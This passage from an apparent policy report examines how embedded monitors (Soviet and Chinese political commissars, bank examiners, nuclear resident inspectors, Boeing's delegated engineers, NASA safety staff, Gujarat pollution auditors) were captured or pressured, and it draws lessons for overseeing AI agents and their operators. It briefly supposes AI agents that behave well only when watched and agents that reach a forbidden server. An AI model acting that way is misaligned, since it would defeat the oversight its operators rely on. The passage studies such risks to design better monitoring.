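The statute of August 1937 went well beyond the decree of 1918. Commander and commissar now signed all of the unit's orders together, although the orders still went out in the commander's name. They jointly rated the unit's officers, and each rating came with a political profile. They also acted together on appointments, removals and recommendations for promotion. In 1918 the commissar had been responsible for the commander's loyalty but not for how he fought. The most important change was that he now shared responsibility for combat readiness, weapons and supplies, so reporting that his regiment was unfit to fight also meant reporting his own failure.

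Even with these powers, not every commissar was vigilant. In April 1938 the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* complained that many remained passive spectators of the specialists' work, or mere appendages to the commander. The newspaper wanted more militancy, so its complaint is poor evidence of how many commissars were passive. But it does suggest that a monitor can defer to an operator even when their formal authority is equal.

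By then the purge was killing or imprisoning commissars as well as commanders. According to Western figures collected by Bruz, the victims included at least 20,000 political workers, among them all 17 army commissars, 25 of 28 corps commissars and 34 of 36 brigade commissars. The political scientist Timothy Colton concluded that some commissars helped the purge and some obstructed it, but most tried to survive it. If a commissar denounced nobody, the secret police might accuse him of shielding enemies, so his reports probably reflected his own fear as much as the commander's conduct.

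In August 1940 the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, which acted for the Soviet legislature between sessions, restored one-man command. Its decree, *Commissars Converted into Political Deputies* (1940), justified this on the grounds that the commissars had fulfilled their basic tasks and commanders had grown much stronger. The army's poor performance against Finland the previous winter probably mattered too, although the Presidium did not mention it. The political officer became the deputy, and so the subordinate, of the commander he had been watching. The military councils of armies and districts took over daily supervision of political work.

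Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, and 24 days later the Presidium brought the commissars back. It explained in *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941) that the war had complicated the work of regimental and divisional commanders, who needed help in military as well as political matters. According to Connolly, Soviet forces were also collapsing, and people in Ukraine were welcoming the Germans as liberators. The new commissar was as fully responsible as the commander for every military task. He had to strengthen the commander's authority while keeping "rigid control" over how the unit carried out the high command's orders.

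The Presidium abolished the post for good on 9 October 1942. It conceded in *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942) that the system had grown out of distrust of commanders, but argued that commanders had since proved their devotion in battle. It also warned that commissars could come to hinder the running of the army, and that the post put the commissars themselves in a false position. The Presidium also had a practical motive. Its decree ordered that more commissars be transferred to command posts, and TIME's *No More Commissars* noted at the time that this would supply thousands of officers to replace those who had died that summer.

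### The deputy who stayed

After 1942, the political officer remained as the *zampolit*, a deputy commander for political affairs who looked after education, morale and propaganda. He no longer signed military orders, but he kept some influence over the commander. The Main Political Administration, to which he reported, helped select, assign and politically evaluate officers. RAND's *Political controls in the Red Army* (1966) reported that political assessments kept officers unsure of their status, and that party leaders accepted some loss of morale and efficiency in exchange for detailed control.

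Colton argued in a 1979 book that zampolit and commander were for the most part not in conflict, though Western observers generally assumed they were. Connolly offered a reason two years later. The zampolit organised "socialist competition", the contests in training and discipline by which the army ranked its units, while the commander answered for everything the unit did. Good results helped both men's careers, and each needed the other's support to get them. Connolly therefore expected them to cooperate and considered this a healthy balance.

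It is less reassuring for a distant principal. If both men benefit from a good score, neither gains by reporting that it is false. Tirole expects collusion when interests are shared in this way, and neither man needs to bribe the other. It is hard to establish how often this happened. Colton relied heavily on the military press and published memoirs, and Connolly on the army newspaper, where stories of disputes between the two officers ended with uplifting party language. Soviet editors were unlikely to print an account of a zampolit and a commander hiding a failed exercise together.

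### Dual leadership in the Chinese army

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed wing of the Communist Party and has had political officers since the 1920s. They serve in every unit from the company upwards, and at the higher levels they are called *political commissars*. The commissar and the commander hold equal authority. Lim (2026), in *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?*, explains that major decisions formally belong to the unit's party committee, with a standing committee of five or six leading members making them day to day. The commissar is usually the committee's secretary and the commander its deputy secretary. Once the committee has decided, the commander carries out the military part and the commissar the political part. In an emergency, the commander can decide alone and account for it to the committee afterwards.

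*PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US Army's Transformation and Training Command, describes how Chinese army units approve plans and promotions. The staff drafts a plan, the party committee reviews it, the political officer approves it on behalf of the Party, and the commander gives final approval. For a promotion, the commander recommends a candidate, and the political officer and committee approve the choice. The political officer also manages personnel files and watches the unit's members, including the commander, for corruption and departures from party policy.

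Commanders rate commanders and political officers rate political officers, in two separate chains. Analysts disagree about how much the commissar contributes to the commander's rating. According to T2COM, the commissar gives no specific input to it but reports on the commander's loyalty and adherence to party policy. Lim writes that the commissar makes no formal evaluation but gives the commander's superior his view of the commander's performance. T2COM cites a 2003 Chinese handbook and Lim cites a 2020 study of the navy, so they may be describing different services or different years. On either account, the commander knows that the commissar reports on him to people who can affect his career.

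The commissar is only partly a monitor because he shares command power. If the committee adopts a bad plan, he probably chaired the meeting, so when he reports on how the commander handled the plan, he is also reporting on his own decision. The head of engineering in the software company is in the same position.

The two careers also overlap. *China's Military Political Commissar System in Comparative Perspective* (Allen, Chao and Kinsella, 2013) reports that many political officers start out as junior officers on the command track. Lim mentions a naval commissar who took over a frigate from its captain during a clash with Vietnam in 1988, and three air force commissars who later commanded the air force. A commissar with this background can judge military work far better than most of Trotsky's commissars could. He may also hope to command one day, which would give him a reason not to make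 enemies among commanders.

Scholars disagree on which of the two officers dominates. Lim cites an argument that commissars have always been the weaker party in practice, because commanders and their subordinates outnumber political officers on the committees. He considers the evidence uncertain. If the argument is right, a commissar can lose a vote and then have to help carry out the decision he opposed.

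T2COM counts accountability among the system's strengths, reasoning that an extra layer of oversight makes corruption less likely. Recent purges cast doubt on that. Xi Jinping has repeatedly removed senior officers, and Air Force Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* mentions nine generals and officials whom the Party recently expelled in an anti-corruption drive. China's defence ministry announced nine such expulsions in October 2025. Its list included Miao Hua, who had run the department in charge of political work across the armed forces, and the political commissars of the army and the navy.

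If the charges are true, the people at the top of the monitoring hierarchy were corrupt. Outsiders cannot check the charges, and a leader may use corruption cases to remove rivals. The charges are plausible, though, because an officer who approves promotions can take bribes for them.

### Did political officers make armies fight worse?

Timothy Heath, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, thinks that political controls weaken the PLA considerably. In *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* (2025), he argues that the PLA exists above all to keep the Communist Party in power, a case he repeated in January 2026. Egypt Independent reported his estimate that political topics take up to 40% of training time. He also believes that divided command makes commanders slower and less flexible and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not 10 Feet Tall*, that promotion favours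 loyalty over merit.

A later RAND study of Chinese command (2026) similarly concludes that dual command would remain a structural weakness even if the Party embraced *mission command*, in which superiors set a goal and let subordinates choose the means.

Lim disputes how much the delay matters. He argues that most military decisions are not urgent and that disagreement can improve them. Western commanders already accept limits from military lawyers and foreign policy advisers. But these advisers do not share command, and Lim himself tentatively proposes a political officer one rank below the commander, which would remove much of what his critics object to.

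The PLA has fought no large war since 1979, so these assessments rest on its structure and habits rather than on recent battles. Caitlin Talmadge notes in her dissertation, *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (2011), that Chinese forces performed excellently against the United States in 1950 and against India in 1962, but poorly against Vietnam in 1979. The Party controlled the army closely throughout this period, so its control cannot by itself explain why the results changed.

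Talmadge developed the argument into a book, *The Dictator's Army* (2015). Her starting point is that nearly all governments intervene in their armies, so what matters is how they do it. She looks at four areas:

- *Promotions* can depend on competence in battle, or on loyalty alone.
- *Training* can be frequent and realistic, or leaders can restrict it.
- *Command* can lie with officers in the field, or leaders can centralise it and split it up.
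- *Information* can move freely between units and ranks, or leaders can keep units from talking to each other.

Rulers who fear a coup tend to choose the harmful version of each, since an army that fights well can also overthrow them.

Talmadge tests this on pairs of countries at war that were otherwise similar. North and South Vietnam had similar populations, levels of development and colonial histories, and the South received enormous American aid. The South's leaders generally chose the harmful practices, and their army fought poorly. The North's leaders intervened just as much, but in ways that strengthened their army, which had political officers. Her most telling case is the South's 1st Division, which the country's leaders treated better than the rest of the army. In the major battles it performed almost as well as Northern units, although it fought for the same losing state as the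 other Southern divisions.

Her second pair, Iran and Iraq in the 1980s, supports the same conclusion. Both governments began their war with harmful practices, and most of the first six years were a bloody stalemate. In the early battles, Iranian units that had trained under the Shah showed more tactical skill than the revolutionary volunteers.

These comparisons show that an army can have political officers and fight well, but not what the political officers contributed. Talmadge compares whole sets of practices, and an army could promote for loyalty, restrict training and split up command without having political officers. A government that fears its officers may also adopt political officers and the harmful practices together, so the political officers could get blamed for damage that the other practices did. To settle this, we would need to compare two armies with the same training, promotions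 and command, only one of which had political officers, but no war has provided such a pair.

The Soviet reversals also fail to show whether commissars helped or hurt the army's performance, because many other things differed between the two periods, including the surprise of the invasion, the army's experience and its supply of weapons. A defender of the commissars could point out that the disasters of June 1941 began under one-man command, ten months after the Presidium had abolished them. A critic could reply that the Soviet counter-offensive at Stalingrad came in November 1942, a month after the commissars' final abolition.

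The purge is the hardest of these influences to separate from monitoring. According to a Soviet history published in 1965, the army lost a fifth of its officers in 1937 and 1938. The purge deprived the army of their skill and taught the survivors that initiative could be dangerous. Commissars took part, but many were also victims, and Stalin could have purged the army without them. We can therefore infer little from the purge about how officers behave when the worst consequence of a monitor's report is a poor rating.

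Lost training time is a separate problem. If Heath's estimate is right, political study takes up to two days in five from a PLA unit's training, but a political officer could watch a commander without teaching anybody. Shared command is the feature of the role that most clearly slows decisions, because a second person has to agree before anything happens. The commissar of 1918 caused less delay because he reported bad plans instead of blocking them. Later versions of the role made him answerable for results, which gave him a reason to interfere in everything.

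There is fair evidence that armies fight worse when leaders promote for loyalty, restrict training and divide command. There is much weaker evidence that watching and reporting alone do similar damage. Evidence that this monitoring kept armies loyal is also thin, because governments that used political officers relied on secret police and party membership as well.

### From commanders to AI operators

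Commissars looked mainly for disloyalty, which leaves few traces until somebody acts on it. An officer could not prove his loyalty or easily challenge a political profile that described him as disloyal. The monitor in the software company has an easier task because the operator's actions are recorded. He can see that she relabelled Wednesday's run as a failed test, and she can use the same records to dispute his account. This advantage disappears if the board asks him to rate her "commitment to safety" instead of what she did.

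The monitor is closer to the commissar's position when he watches the AI agents. The Bolsheviks needed the tsarist officers' skill but could not be sure what they wanted. A company that depends on AI agents may be equally unsure what they will do when nobody is checking. In both cases, good conduct under observation is weak evidence of good conduct at other times, since even a disloyal officer had good reason to give sensible orders while the commissar stood beside him. The Bolsheviks could threaten the officer, but a company has no obvious equivalent for an AI agent.

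The absence of coercion probably also improves the monitor's dealings with the operator. A Soviet commander in 1937 could lose his life, so he would have offered almost anything for a favourable report. The software company's operator could lose a bonus or at most her job, so she has less reason to bribe her monitor to stay silent, and he can report her without fearing that he will ruin her life.

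Monitors who lack technical skill would have almost the same problem as commissars who lacked military skill. A commissar who couldn't tell a retreat from a betrayal had to either trust the commander or obstruct him. A monitor who can't follow the code has to accept what the operator and the agents tell him or flag everything that looks odd. The PLA's answer, to recruit monitors from among the operators, would help, but it would also give the software company a monitor who hopes to get the operator's job.

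Shared responsibility may be the easiest mistake to repeat. After a bad month, a board might make the monitor "jointly accountable" for releasing on time, thinking this will make him more helpful, much as the Presidium reasoned in July 1941. The monitor would then have the same reasons as the operator to relabel a failed run. A board short of skilled people could also lose its monitors the way the Red Army did in 1942, by moving them into operators' jobs. Such a shortage is likely to come when the work is most hurried and most needs watching.

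## What happened when inspectors were stationed inside banks, reactors and aircraft makers?

Civilian inspectors resemble the monitor in the software company more closely than political officers do, because the people they watch usually have money, a deadline or a career at stake. The United States has put such inspectors inside its largest banks and its nuclear plants. In aviation and spaceflight it relied more on safety staff whose pay or funding came from the manufacturer or the programme.

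### Examiners inside the largest banks

The New York Fed, one of the regional banks of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises several of the country's largest banks. The New York Fed (2014) described teams of 12 to 40 examiners for each large firm, many with desks inside the bank. The examiners are hired, instructed and paid by the New York Fed, so they don't formally report to the bank they examine. By law, the bank must give them any document they ask for. Examiners can criticise a bank's practices and press for corrections, and the Federal Reserve can impose fines or limit the bank's growth. But an examiner's findings first go through several layers of review, so she shares the power to evaluate the bank with her superiors.

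In 1997 David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, advised the New York Fed to monitor banks continuously instead of examining them once at the end of the year. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked Beim to find out why examiners had missed the danger. According to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, Beim's team interviewed dozens of employees in 2009 with no subject off limits, because the report was meant to stay secret. The report became public in 2011, when a federal inquiry into the crisis released its documents.

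Beim found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, and that layers of review weakened their findings. Several employees thought supervisors had deferred too much to the banks. One said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to delete the remark, and he refused.

Bloomberg News reported from the same study that in-house examiners relied on good relationships with bankers to do their work, and often believed that avoiding confrontation helped. A bank can hand over every document an examiner requests, and the examiner may still be unable to make sense of them. Beim had seen this as a banker, when he once explained swaps (contracts to exchange streams of payments) to regulators who came away with only a basic understanding.

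The New York Fed then hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with over 13 years of compliance experience. She started work inside Goldman Sachs in the autumn of 2011 and lost her job about seven months later. She had secretly recorded some 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and a radio programme used the recordings for their account in 2014.

The Spanish bank Santander once paid Goldman to hold shares in its Brazilian subsidiary temporarily, which lowered Santander's capital requirement. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, thought the deal was legal but meant to make Santander look healthier than it was. The New York Fed's general counsel restrained him. After a meeting with Goldman, one examiner worried that pushing too hard would discourage the bank from disclosing such deals in future, although the law required Goldman to answer examiners' questions.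 William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, later told senators that his staff had consulted the Bank of Spain, judged the deal legal, and made Goldman correct any suggestion that the Fed had approved it.

Segarra's main task was to determine whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She concluded that it had none that met the Fed's guidance, and specialists stationed at other banks agreed. Then a colleague pointed to a section on conflicts in Goldman's published code of conduct. Silva urged her to write that Goldman had the basic pieces of a policy and needed to improve it dramatically. She refused, but offered to submit her finding and let her superiors overrule it. Silva dismissed her a week later.

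The New York Fed said it had dismissed her only for her performance and had taken her concerns seriously. Goldman said it had long taken a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest. A judge rejected her lawsuit because the facts did not fit the statute, without deciding whether she was right. Some colleagues found her abrasive, and Silva's wording may have described Goldman's documents more accurately than "no policy" did. The recordings therefore do not establish why she lost her job.

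Segarra's case is better evidence about procedure. Her managers wanted her to change the finding before she submitted it. If they had overruled her afterwards, the file would have contained both judgments, and someone more senior could have asked for the reasons. The software company's board could protect itself by keeping the monitor's original grade on file whenever anyone changes it. Nothing in ProPublica's account suggests that Goldman asked for Segarra's dismissal. The pressure she described came from her own agency, so a reporting line outside the bank could not prevent it.

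Dudley described the Fed's reforms at a November 2014 hearing, published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* (2015). Examiners had to move to another institution after three to five years and spend more time at headquarters. Their annual reviews now considered whether they spoke up. A committee from across the Federal Reserve, on which New York had 3 of 16 seats, made the important decisions.

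Beim told the senators that this was not enough, because a committee added more vetting and he thought the Fed needed more independent thinkers. He also wanted examiners to wait three years before joining a bank they had supervised, because hopes of a better-paid job there were bound to affect their judgment. The existing one-year limit covered only certain officers, and the Fed could waive it. Norbert Michel of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, objected that a longer ban would require higher salaries and produce officials with little reason to care about anything except keeping their jobs. Beim answered that examiners should be paid for performance, which again raises the problem of how to measure it.

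### What banks did when their supervisors left

An examiner who defers to a bank may still restrain it, so evidence of deference cannot show how the bank would behave without her. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied a case in which supervision nearly stopped.

The Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock, Arkansas, supervised savings and loan associations, or *thrifts*, in five states. Thrifts took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. Supervisors visited them regularly but were not stationed there. In September 1983 the Home Loan Bank moved to Dallas for better transport links with its members. It moved quickly and offered staff little help to relocate, and 37 of the 48 employees in its supervision division resigned. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they divided almost 500 thrifts between them.

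Because the reason for the move had nothing to do with the thrifts' finances, it came close to a controlled experiment. In the working paper behind the article, Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared federally chartered thrifts in the district with others that followed the same federal rules:

effect of lost supervision = change among the district's thrifts − change among other thrifts

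The share of assets in risky property investments, such as construction loans, rose more in the district than elsewhere, after adjustment for local conditions. The difference averaged about 3.5 percentage points over roughly two years and was more than 7 points by the end of 1985. The district's thrifts also grew 15–21% more. The average thrift's net worth was only about 3.5% of its assets at the time, so modest losses on the extra loans could have ruined many thrifts.

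The reported capital of the district's thrifts, their cushion against losses, rose slightly relative to assets. But these thrifts had made more use of accounting items such as goodwill, and without those items their capital fell by about 1% of assets relative to other thrifts. An operator who improves the figures the board sees while neglecting the rest would produce a similar pattern.

Oil prices could also explain the increased risk-taking, since the district included Texas and Louisiana. Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, two states that produced little oil, and still found more risk-taking in Arkansas. They found no comparable change at similar commercial banks, which had a different supervisor, in the same district.

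Early in 1986, other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week campaign, and risk stopped rising. The visitors knew almost nothing about the individual thrifts. Inspectors therefore do not seem to need long familiarity with an institution to deter risk-taking. That is encouraging for rotating inspectors, although the campaign did not test rotation directly.

Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lapse caused about 24 additional failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. These are rough estimates that apply failure patterns from other districts to the extra risk, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Thrifts that failed in the district were also about three times as likely as failed thrifts elsewhere to have fallen below the minimum net worth a year earlier, which suggests that supervisors closed them late.

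The supervisors could demand corrections as well as watch, so the study does not isolate the effect of watching. Thrifts also had little capital and had just been allowed to make riskier loans, so the temptation to take risks was unusually strong. But *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* finds a similar relationship under more ordinary conditions. Among otherwise similar US banks, those that received more supervisory attention held safer loans and were less volatile, and they did not have lower growth or profits.

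US bank supervision has become narrower since then. In June 2025 the Federal Reserve removed reputational risk from its examinations, and that autumn it told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks instead of procedures and documentation. Silva's concern about the Santander deal was partly reputational, and Segarra's finding was about a missing policy, so examiners would probably have less room to pursue either today. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, also planned to cut the supervision staff at its Washington headquarters by about 30% by the end of 2026. That cut is much smaller than the 1983 loss and affects different staff, so Kandrac and Schlusche's results do not predict a similar rise in risk. Supporters of the narrower focus argue that examiners had spent too much time on paperwork that did little to make banks safer.

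### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States. Its inspectors once worked from regional offices and visited plants periodically, so they relied heavily on the plants' own records. In 1978 the NRC began to station *resident inspectors* at the plants to observe the work directly. It expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. An operating site now normally has at least two resident inspectors.

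The NRC employs the resident inspectors, who report to its regional offices. Federal regulations require the plant to give them an office and the same immediate access that regular employees have, which is close to what an embedded evaluator would want. Plant staff may not warn each other that an inspector is on the way unless the inspector asks them to. The inspectors do not run the reactor or order shutdowns. They report violations to the NRC, which decides how serious these are, inspects more if necessary, and can order a shutdown.

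A resident inspector can usually stay at a site for no more than seven years. The NRC also bars its inspectors from owning shares in many nuclear companies and restricts personal ties that could compromise their judgment, such as a relative's job at the plant. These rules are hard to apply in a small town where the plant may be the largest employer. An inspector's children may go to school with the operators' children, and an inspector who avoids everyone connected with the plant may have few other people to socialize with.

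The best-known failure was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in March 2002 that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid. At one spot, only a thin stainless-steel lining was holding back the cooling water. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have found the corrosion but missed it because its inspections and its assessments of the company had given it an inaccurate picture of the plant. Inspectors had seen signs of leaking acid but had not recognised how serious they were.

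Employees of FirstEnergy, the company that ran the plant, made this worse by giving the NRC false information about the condition of the lid. The company acknowledged this and agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million. The NRC had also considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but accepted a date in February 2002. Its inspector general found that a wish to limit the cost to FirstEnergy had influenced this decision, though the NRC's chairman disputed this. If the inspector general was right, the agency might still have hesitated even if more alert resident inspectors had found the hole earlier. The NRC afterwards tightened its inspections of reactor lids and trained inspectors to recognise damage from boric acid.

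The NRC still had resident inspectors in 2025, but the agency was under pressure to change. In May, President Trump ordered it to rewrite its regulations, with final versions due by November 2026, and to revise its oversight of reactors to reduce unnecessary burdens. The administration also wants to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050. In June 2025, Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners. A plant still cannot dismiss its resident inspector, but the agency's leaders now have more reason to consider how their decisions affect the industry's growth. Some of the rules may well have costs that outweigh their safety benefits, and removing those would not weaken the inspectors.

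### Aircraft makers that check their own designs

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that an aircraft design meets safety rules, but it lacks the engineers to check every part itself, so it authorises employees of the manufacturer to do some of the work on its behalf. It used to appoint them individually. Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization, which Boeing has used since 2009, it instead authorises a unit of the company. Boeing chose and managed the unit's members, who numbered about 1,500, while the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

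A unit member at Boeing could see designs and test results that an outside inspector might not know to ask for, and could refuse to approve a design that broke the rules. In principle that was more power than a bank examiner has. But Boeing also paid and promoted the unit's members, and a refusal might delay a colleague's project.

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a false reading from one sensor caused flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a 2012 simulator test and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee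 found no evidence that they had told the agency.

The committee also published a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the respondents among these employees reported potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A 2019 review by ten aviation authorities also found signs of undue pressure on members of the unit who worked on the MAX. Neither finding shows that pressure caused anyone to approve the faulty software, since people can misjudge a design without being pressured. The survey is still valuable because Boeing conducted it before the crashes, so respondents weren't trying to explain them.

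The FAA's own staff also came under pressure. The committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts after Boeing objected. Like Segarra, these experts lost disputes inside their own regulators.

Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that prohibits interference with unit members and requires the FAA to approve their appointment. Boeing also reorganised the unit. In 2024 an expert panel requested by Congress found that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers at Boeing, which still employed the unit members, could retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings.

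This risk persisted. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in penalties against Boeing for violations in 2023 and 2024. Among other things, it alleged that an employee had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had found did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could keep to its delivery schedule. The FAA had already renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025. Later in September it let Boeing resume issuing final certificates for some individual aircraft, a task the FAA had earlier taken back. Boeing and the FAA would issue these certificates in alternate weeks.

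### The safety staff of the space shuttle

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, examined why NASA's safety staff had made so little difference. The staff worked close to the shuttle programme, attended its meetings and could raise objections. But the programme provided much of their funding, and the safety office at headquarters had little direct authority over them. During the flight, safety representatives attended the meetings where managers discussed the foam but did not press the engineers' concerns.

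The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would control the technical requirements and decide whether the programme could depart from them. Such departures especially concerned the board because foam had struck earlier shuttles, and managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. Someone with no launch date to meet would find it easier to ask why a known violation of the design rules had become routine.

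The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. NASA created an independent technical authority, but by 2006 it had moved much of it into the engineering departments of its field centres. The move kept the authority outside the programme's management and brought it closer to engineers who understood the work. But the authority's independence then depended partly on the centres' directors, and the centres relied on the programmes for much of their work.

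### Where the pressure entered

At Boeing and NASA, the people whose schedules slipped because of an objection could influence the pay or budget of whoever raised it. The bank examiners and resident inspectors worked for separate agencies, which removed the most direct form of pressure. But their findings still had to pass through those agencies, which had their own reasons to avoid a confrontation. The New York Fed wanted banks to volunteer information and did not want to exceed its legal powers. The NRC may have given too much weight to the cost of a shutdown. Employing monitors separately therefore moves some of the pressure further up the reporting line, where they have less influence over it.

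Monitors with more access also tended to have less independence. Boeing's unit members knew the aircraft best and depended most on its manufacturer. The supervisors who arrived in Texas in 1986 did not know the thrifts, yet risk-taking stopped rising. The resident nuclear inspectors come closest to having both access and independence, because they have the access of employees but work for a separate employer. Even they missed a hole in a reactor lid. A competent supervisor could see the thrifts' risky loans in their accounts, whereas the corrosion in the lid was under deposits that the inspectors had misread. A monitor who watches AI agents could face either kind of problem. A newcomer may easily spot an agent with access to a forbidden server, while someone who has sat beside the operator for years could miss a subtle flaw in its code.

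Almost all of these cases became known because something had gone wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often monitors succeed. Suppose inspectors catch 19 out of 20 dangerous faults. The operators repair those 19 and production continues, but the twentieth causes an accident and an official inquiry. Someone who read only the inquiries would see only the inspectors' failures. It is also possible to give inspectors too much credit, because a plant that runs safely for ten years with an inspector might have done so without one.

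Inquiries also look for pressure only after a disaster. If investigators questioned safety staff at a manufacturer with a good record, they might find that many felt pressure too. To learn whether pressure leads to accidents, we would need the same survey from companies that had accidents and companies that didn't. Kandrac and Schlusche largely avoid this problem because they follow thrifts with and without normal supervision, including those that never failed. The alternating weeks at Boeing could allow a similar comparison if the FAA recorded the faults that each group found in similar aircraft.

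Records of ordinary inspections would also help. The NRC publishes its inspection reports, so outsiders can at least count the problems that resident inspectors found at plants where no accident followed. US bank examiners' findings are mostly confidential, partly because news of a weakness could start a run on the bank. The software company could record every fault its monitor reports, what the operator did about it and how much damage it might have caused. The damage estimate would always be a guess, and both the monitor and the operator would have reasons to distort it.

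## Which safeguards of independence have been tested, and which worked?

To find out whether a safeguard makes monitors report more, researchers have to compare monitors who do similar work under different rules. They have done this well for pay, fairly well for rotation, and hardly at all for protection from dismissal.

### Assignment and pay

A monitor whose next contract depends on the firm he monitors has a reason to report favorably on it. The best test of a remedy took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

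An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the firm's certificate for a false report. But while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, the average price was about 24,000, and auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

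Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. The new rules ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
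- Staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took new measurements at some plants still audited under the old rules. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants within the legal limit, with most readings just below it. The colleges found 59% of the plants above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. Under the new rules, about 5% did, a reduction of roughly 80%.

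Some audit firms worked at plants under the new rules and at other plants at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% cut in emissions. This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the highest readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

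Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's pattern of enforcement probably explains this. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor. In the software company, the operator would likewise have little reason to stop minor breaches if the board reacted only to disasters.

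The experiment doesn't show which of the four parts worked, because every treated plant received all four. There were too few plants to test each part separately, and the parts also depend on each other. If nobody rechecks the readings, a better-paid auditor can keep the extra money and still take a bribe. If the plant still chooses its auditor, a reputation for leniency brings in business even when readings are rechecked. And an auditor whom the regulator assigns but underpays cannot afford to measure anything.

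There are some clues about the effects of individual parts. Reported pollution at the treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors who had recently been rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, apparently because they thought they might be rechecked there too. However, the researchers didn't randomise either change separately, so something else could have contributed.

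Factory audits provide further evidence on pay. Many brands have auditors check whether their suppliers follow a code of conduct on matters such as working conditions. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. Suppliers who pay for their own audits may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it covers many more countries and industries. Outside evaluators of AI systems face the same conflict if the developer funds their work.

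Gujarat's regulator approved the reforms in 2012 and, once the High Court had agreed, introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator's officials can choose who audits a plant, according to J-PAL. But *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which supported the experiment, reports that on-site rechecks had not begun by 2019 and that officials read through the audit reports instead. The brief suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have delayed the rechecks.

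Nobody has shown that the reduced version works as well as the full one. A plant that cannot choose its auditor can still bribe him, and without rechecks he risks little by accepting. India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Random assignment is the cheapest part to copy because software can do it.

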